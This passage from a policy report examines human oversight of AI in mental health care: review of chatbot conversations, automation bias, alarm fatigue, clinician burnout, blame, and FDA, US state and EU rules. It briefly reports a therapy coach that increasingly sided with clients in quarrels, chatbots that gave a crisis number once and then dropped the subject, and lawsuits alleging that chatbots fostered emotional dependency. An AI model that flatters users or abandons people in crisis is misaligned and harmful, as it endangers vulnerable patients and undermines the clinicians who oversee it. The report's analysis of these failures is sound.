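Google's later Boston study used live supervision and let AMIE tell patients about possible diagnoses itself. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, present live supervision and later review as two possible approaches and say that larger, controlled studies should follow. One may be the trial Google is running with the US healthcare provider Included Health, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual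 care*. Included Health (2026) has also announced a published framework for its own patient-facing assistant, with set escalation paths and clinician oversight. To show whether human review helps distressed patients, a trial would have to include such patients and record how long each waited for a human.

### Reading conversations afterwards

Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians can't safely check every output of a mental health AI, because people struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. In the classic research behind this claim, done by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. A therapist will probably find her own client's messages more interesting than a dial, so her attention may last longer. But reviewers could still become careless if almost everything they read is fine.

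The argument from cost is weaker. Clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach over ten months, and more than half of Grow Therapy's 25,000 or more therapists had at least one client who used it. That averages fewer than three conversations a month for each of those therapists. They could probably read their own clients' conversations afterwards, though some would have more to read than others and somebody would have to pay for the time. Approving every reply in advance is much less practical, because the client would have to wait each time.

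A language model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers read a subset. They give priority to safety events and read a larger share of the conversations that have low scores or are unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. These reviewers found low quality about four times as often in conversations the model had flagged for it as in the rest.

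That ratio says little about how many poor conversations the model misses. Suppose it flags 10% of conversations, and 40% of those are poor, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, the flagged group contains 40 poor ones and the unflagged group 90, so more than two-thirds go unflagged. (These percentages are invented, because the company published only the ratio.)

Review still led to useful changes. Clinicians found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach increasingly took clients' side in quarrels as conversations went on, so the company gave the coach less of the earlier conversation. The company reports that both changes worked, but gives no figures. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company and a fourth advises it.

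The random sample of unflagged conversations is the most important part of such a review, as it would have been in the audit of Ash. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of paediatric advice in which AI judges using a pass-or-fail scale passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe. They also recommend hiding the AI judge's verdict from human reviewers.

### Automation bias

AHRQ, a US government agency that studies health care quality, distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine poorly because it is usually right. The same nurse may show bias by accepting a "low risk" label on a case that worries her, and complacency by no longer opening the cases that the software has closed.

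In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by having 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct 46% of the time and the least experienced only 20%. Experience helped, but it was far from enough. The study did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so part of the gap between the results with right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones improving accuracy.

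The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the AI's reasoning keeps clinicians from over-relying on it. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure from written cases with 73% accuracy on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. Kadem and Al-Khazraji, in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, describe more encouraging research outside medicine, in which simple explanations reduced over-reliance on AI in hard tasks.

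Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. The participants were ordinary people choosing ingredients for meals, so the effect could be different for nurses.

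Kadem and Al-Khazraji would go further and have the software monitor signs such as pupil size and, if the clinician seems disengaged, withdraw or call for more oversight. They haven't tested the idea, and many clinicians would object to having their eyes monitored. A simpler option is for the clinic to ask the nurse, before she sees the software's rating, how soon she would ring the man.

### Alarm fatigue

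Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false or unimportant ones. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Visits with many reminders probably also involve more complicated patients, so the reminders may not explain the whole drop.

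Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One interrupted doctors in the same way for every alert, and they complied with 34% of the most severe ones. The other displayed alerts according to severity, and doctors there complied with 100% of the most severe ones, although this was largely because the system blocked them from continuing with a severe interaction. Compliance with all alerts was also higher at the second hospital, at 29% compared with 10%.

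A clinic can use the same principle, though locking a nurse's screen can't force her to have a good conversation. If a patient says he intends to act, an alarm should ring until somebody accepts the case. A vague remark about being a burden can go on a list that a named nurse works through the same day. Staff should also be able to mark false alarms with one click, so the clinic can see which rules produce them.

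### Workload and emotional exhaustion

Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors who received AI drafts of replies to patients spent about 22% longer reading and no less time replying. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an interface in which the AI only organises data and flags urgent cases for a clinician to review. It concludes that better AI or a better interface won't necessarily reduce doctors' workload when the stakes are high. Doctors who have to answer for a report have good reason to keep checking it.

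Escalation also changes the kind of work that reaches a clinician. Suppose a nurse used to answer 40 messages a day, two of them from people in despair. The assistant now handles the other 38, and the clinic fills her time with escalations from nine more nurses' patients. She now has 20 conversations about despair every day, with no routine messages between them. A 2018 review by Kitchingman and colleagues found signs of stress, burnout and distress among telephone crisis workers, who do similar work, and warned that distressed workers may respond less well to callers. The studies were few and mostly weak, but the risk is plausible enough to plan for.

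Measures to prevent burnout have had modest success. In 2016 West and colleagues pooled studies of doctors and found that programmes such as stress-management training and shorter shifts lowered the share with burnout from 54% to 44%. None of these programmes dealt with AI escalations. A clinic could limit how many crisis conversations one person takes per shift, mix them with other work, and let a nurse decline a case that is too close to her own life. The limit would need more staff, so a clinic that expects AI to save money should budget for them.

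### Loss of skill

AHRQ also warns that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised and the patients may have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

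Clinicians' ability to recognise distress may decline in the same way, although that is only an inference from a very different skill. A nurse who mostly sees patients already labelled "possible suicide risk" gets little practice at noticing the risk in the patient who mentions his daughter's driving. She also loses her sense of how ordinary worried patients sound. AHRQ adds that people remember information better if they produced it themselves, so a doctor who reads a history may recall less of it than one who took it.

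Clinicians could keep taking some complete histories without the software, perhaps for one session a week. A clinic would have to test whether that is enough, for instance by counting how many hidden worries its clinicians uncover in simulated patients before the software arrives and again a year later.

### Blame for a system the clinician can't control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this one protects the system and its makers. A supervising clinician is in this position if her name is on every case but she has 90 seconds to read each one.

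Whether a nurse deserves blame usually depends on what she could have known and done, though her legal duties are a separate matter. If the software files the man's remark under "support at home" and she never sees it, she could not have known about it or acted on it. If the alert reaches her with his exact words and an hour to spare, and she ignores it, she could have known and acted. If it was her sixtieth alert that shift and the previous 59 were false, she could still have acted, but whoever set the alert threshold and staffing levels made her mistake likely and deserves much of the blame.

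Accepting the job makes the nurse responsible only for duties she had a real chance to fulfil. Someone could object that oversight means nothing if the overseer can always blame the software. This is partly right, because a clinician who approves cases without reading them has done wrong, even if she could not have read them properly, unless she said so. But when responsibility is shared, the developer, the clinic and the nurse can each blame the others, so the clinic should write down beforehand who is responsible for what: the developer for the detector's claimed performance, the clinic for thresholds and staffing, and the nurse for what she does with the cases she has time to read.

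Blame can also increase automation bias. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, US adults judged a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't involve AI, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A clinician who expects this reaction has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it's wrong. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect, so a clinic should keep those figures on record.

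It is fairer to hold clinicians responsible when they have real control. Grow Therapy's therapists can read their clients' conversations with the coach, switch it off, and decide whether a client gets it back after a safety pause. That last decision could be hard to make well, since the company has published nothing about what happens to clients after they regain access. Therapists should at least be able to discuss it with a colleague.

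Even a clinician who did everything right may feel responsible. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret and gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the man with cancer tells the nurse on the phone that he would never harm himself, and she believes him, but he kills himself a month later, it won't be much comfort to her that she followed the protocol. She will need time away from handling alerts and someone to talk to, and his daughter will need an explanation. Someone senior from the clinic should go with the nurse to give it, because she didn't choose the software or its threshold.

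## What regulators and laws require

Whether the clinic has a legal duty to get a nurse to the man with cancer depends on where he lives and how the law classifies the assistant. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, some more strictly than others. Slides by the FDA (2025) give an app with daily tips for reducing stress as an example of software that isn't a device. An app that helps people diagnosed with anxiety keep up their coping skills falls under "enforcement discretion", meaning the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements. A chatbot that treats depression would normally need authorisation before sale.

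### The FDA committee's advice

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The committee's advice isn't binding, and the chair said the meeting wouldn't focus on general-purpose chatbots. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product that members discussed, a therapy chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with major depression. The patient, who uses it alone at home, has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software.

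FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. Members suggested a "single tap" button for reaching further support, including emergency services. They also wanted trials to start with clinician oversight and to report how often the device missed a safety problem, a figure the audit of Ash couldn't provide.

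The FDA then asked about selling the product without a prescription, first to people who already had a diagnosis, then as a device that diagnoses and treats depression by itself, and finally as one that does this for several conditions. The committee considered all three much riskier. A diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members thought current AI couldn't do these things reliably. They wanted any such device to stop or escalate when it was uncertain or detected a high risk. For patients under 22, they wanted continuous clinician oversight even with a prescription.

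The summary gives no measurements to support its judgement about suicidal thoughts. Later tests suggest that newer chatbots are good at recognising danger when a patient states it openly but often fail to ask about it otherwise, so the committee's doubts now apply mainly to patients who only hint.

One committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company, answered that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Otherwise, a company could comply by assigning one exhausted counsellor to 50,000 people.

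### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not yet issued guidance on medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The official in charge says the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

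Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises the FDA's paper. Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how serious the harm from a wrong output could be and on whether the software informs people, directs them or acts by itself. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. The FDA also asks about software that escalates care. Escalating too little can delay needed treatment, while escalating too much can cause anxiety, unnecessary care and loss of trust. These are the two kinds of harm in the threshold formula, but the agency hasn't said how to weigh them.

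The paper suggests testing the finished device, not just the underlying model, and having independent clinicians read a sample of conversations after release. Both would fill gaps in the published evidence on crisis detection.

No generative AI device for mental health has FDA authorisation. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found none. The FDA has cleared a diabetes app in which a language model talks to patients, according to the law firm Steptoe. In that app a fixed algorithm, not the language model, calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. It is hard to see how therapy could separate conversation from treatment in this way, because the conversation is the treatment.

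Some patients can still get AI therapy that the FDA has not authorised. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies skip authorisation while they provide clinician-supervised care under a new payment scheme in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA expects the companies to apply for authorisation later, using the data they collect. MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four participants, Limbic and SonderMind, are behavioural health companies.

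Limbic's AI phones patients for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. A clinician is responsible for each patient, gets safety alerts in real time and can take over. This arrangement follows the committee's advice fairly closely, but the description comes from the company and omits how many patients each clinician has and how quickly clinicians must respond to alerts. Limbic's chief executive says the scheme's rates are low and the technology lets the company support far more patients, which gives it a financial reason to assign many patients to each clinician.

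### US state laws

Some state laws require chatbots to respond to a crisis, while others keep therapy in the hands of licensed professionals:

| State | In force since | What it covers | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A protocol against suicidal content, including referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
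| New York | November 2025 | AI companions that simulate a sustained relationship | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy and psychotherapy | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Mental and behavioural health care | No AI programmed to do work that would need a licence if a person did it |
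| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, with limits on advertising and the use of data |

The California and New York laws require a referral, but neither requires the company to have a human available. In California, companies must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Injured users there can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

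A clinic's intake assistant probably falls outside both laws because it isn't built to keep up a relationship. But another California law, in force since 2025, applies to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message, the clinic must state in it that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a human. The man with cancer would learn whom to call, but the law wouldn't require anyone to notice what he had written about his daughter.

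In Illinois, a therapist may use AI for tasks such as notes and scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the last ban could stop her from using software that searches clients' messages for suicidal thoughts and alerts her, which the legislature probably didn't intend. The law also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot, even when people tell it the same things they would tell a therapist.

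Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes how states continue to experiment, from restricting chatbots' functions and use of professional titles to letting AI support prescribing under human oversight. These laws may not last. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that a White House framework from March 2026 urges Congress to broadly override state AI regulation. The framework can't override state laws itself, so companies still have to follow them.

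### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

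A clinical system can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as with emergency patient triage and emotion recognition. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

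The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The words a person types aren't biometric data, so the same inference can fall under different rules:

| System | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Intake assistant that suggests a diagnosis | Usually, as a medical device | August 2028 |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes, as a listed use | December 2027 |
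| Software that infers sadness from a voice | Yes, as emotion recognition | December 2027 |
| Software that infers sadness from typed words | Only if it is high-risk for another reason | Depends on the reason |
| General chatbot that people use for support | Usually not | None, though it must disclose that it is AI |

The emotion rules would cover software that inferred guilt from the voice of the man with cancer on the phone, but not software that inferred it from what he typed, even though a mistake could harm him just as much.

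Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception is narrow. A university clinic could use an approved medical device to treat a student, but a hospital couldn't analyse its nurses' voices to find out who was close to burnout. The ban doesn't cover the use of such software on the hospital's patients, because they aren't there as workers or students.

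Article 14 also doesn't require the software to alert anyone. A clinic might comply by having a trained nurse who can open and stop any conversation, even if nothing prompts her to open the one where a patient needs her.

### A crisis number, given once

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that he has thought about killing himself. It gives him the number of a crisis line, he says he doesn't want to call, and it never mentions the subject again. This is how the various rules would probably apply:

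| Rule | Satisfied? |
|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | Probably, because the chatbot made the referral |
| New York's companion law | Probably, though a court could decide that "addressing" the thoughts takes more |
| Illinois's therapy law | No, if the chatbot offers therapy; otherwise the law doesn't require even the number |
| The FDA committee's advice | No, if there is no agreed plan and no route to a clinician |
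| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The number doesn't matter; if the chatbot is high-risk, a human must be able to oversee and stop it |

So this conversation would probably comply with the laws that deal most directly with it, and several chatbots in the refusal audit by Nepal and colleagues often behaved this way. California's wording would probably require another referral if the patient expressed suicidal thoughts again, but not if he went back to talking about his pain.

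Legislators may have chosen the referral because it is easy to check. But California's yearly count will include only how many referrals companies made, not how many people called. A company could raise its count by giving a crisis line's number to everyone who seems sad. It would be more useful to follow up with a sample of users who agree to it, and publish how many spoke to a human within a day.

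### Professional guidance and legal liability

Professional bodies mostly want humans to stay in charge. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, said that a doctor who uses AI is responsible for responding properly to its recommendations. The American Psychological Association has advised the public not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified professional. At the FDA meeting it also called for a public list of authorised tools.

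The American Psychiatric Association's representative told the committee that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. She asked for human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses. Her claim about the evidence was arguably too strong, because at the same meeting Jacobson presented a randomised trial in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. But staff monitored every message in that trial and intervened when needed, so it is weak evidence that Therabot would be safe without that supervision.

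It is less clear who is liable when something goes wrong. Jacobson told the committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility if a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that a company could use FDA authorisation to make it harder for injured patients to sue.

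In the United States, following a safety statute usually doesn't guarantee that a company will win a negligence case, so the chatbot that gave the number once could satisfy California's law and still lead to a lawsuit. Holland & Knight report that families settled five lawsuits in January 2026 over chatbots' alleged role in teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. The families had claimed that the systems lacked escalation protocols and fostered emotional dependency. The settlements give other companies a financial reason to build a handover, but they aren't rulings, so they don't establish that a company is liable for lacking one.

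The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products put on the market from December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. A clinician may still be liable for her own negligence, and strict liability for makers won't help a patient who was harmed because nobody read an alert.

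### The dispute over strict rules

The case for strict rules is that patients can't judge how safe a chatbot is, especially when they are ill. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the FDA committee that people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, which makes the line between a wellness app and a medical device unreliable. She doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow a warning label. Committee members also worried that poor communities would get chatbots while everyone else got clinicians. A state has less reason to pay for clinicians if it lets software stand in for them.

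The opposing argument is that many of these patients have no clinician. The committee itself thought that AI therapy could help people in rural areas, shorten waiting times and offer coping tools to children who can't see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance. Jacobson warned against rigid rules that allow only prescription tools or approve them one diagnosis at a time, since millions of people already use unregulated models. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that low-risk wellness products don't need more regulation. He has a commercial interest in that position, but patients' unmet need for care doesn't depend on it.

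The effect of a rule that takes a product away depends mostly on what people do next. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. Slingshot, which makes Ash, complained that the law had banned apps like Ash and left less regulated chatbots alone. If most of Ash's users in Illinois went to a therapist instead, the law probably helped them. If they went to a general chatbot with weaker safeguards, it probably made them less safe. If they stopped looking for support, the effect depends on how much Ash had been helping.

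This argument is weaker against rules that require supervision than against outright bans. Requiring a company to employ people who can respond to a crisis doesn't take a chatbot away from someone who has no other support, unless it makes the service too expensive to run. The cost would be easier to justify for software that treats depression than for an app that offers breathing exercises. A duty to respond to suicidal disclosures should also cover general chatbots, because many people use them for support whatever the makers intended.

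A state planning a ban could find out fairly cheaply whether it leads patients to turn to humans or only to a different chatbot. The state could survey users of the affected apps before the ban and again six months later, asking where they had gone for help and whether they had spoken to a clinician, and compare their answers with those of users of the same apps in a neighbouring state.
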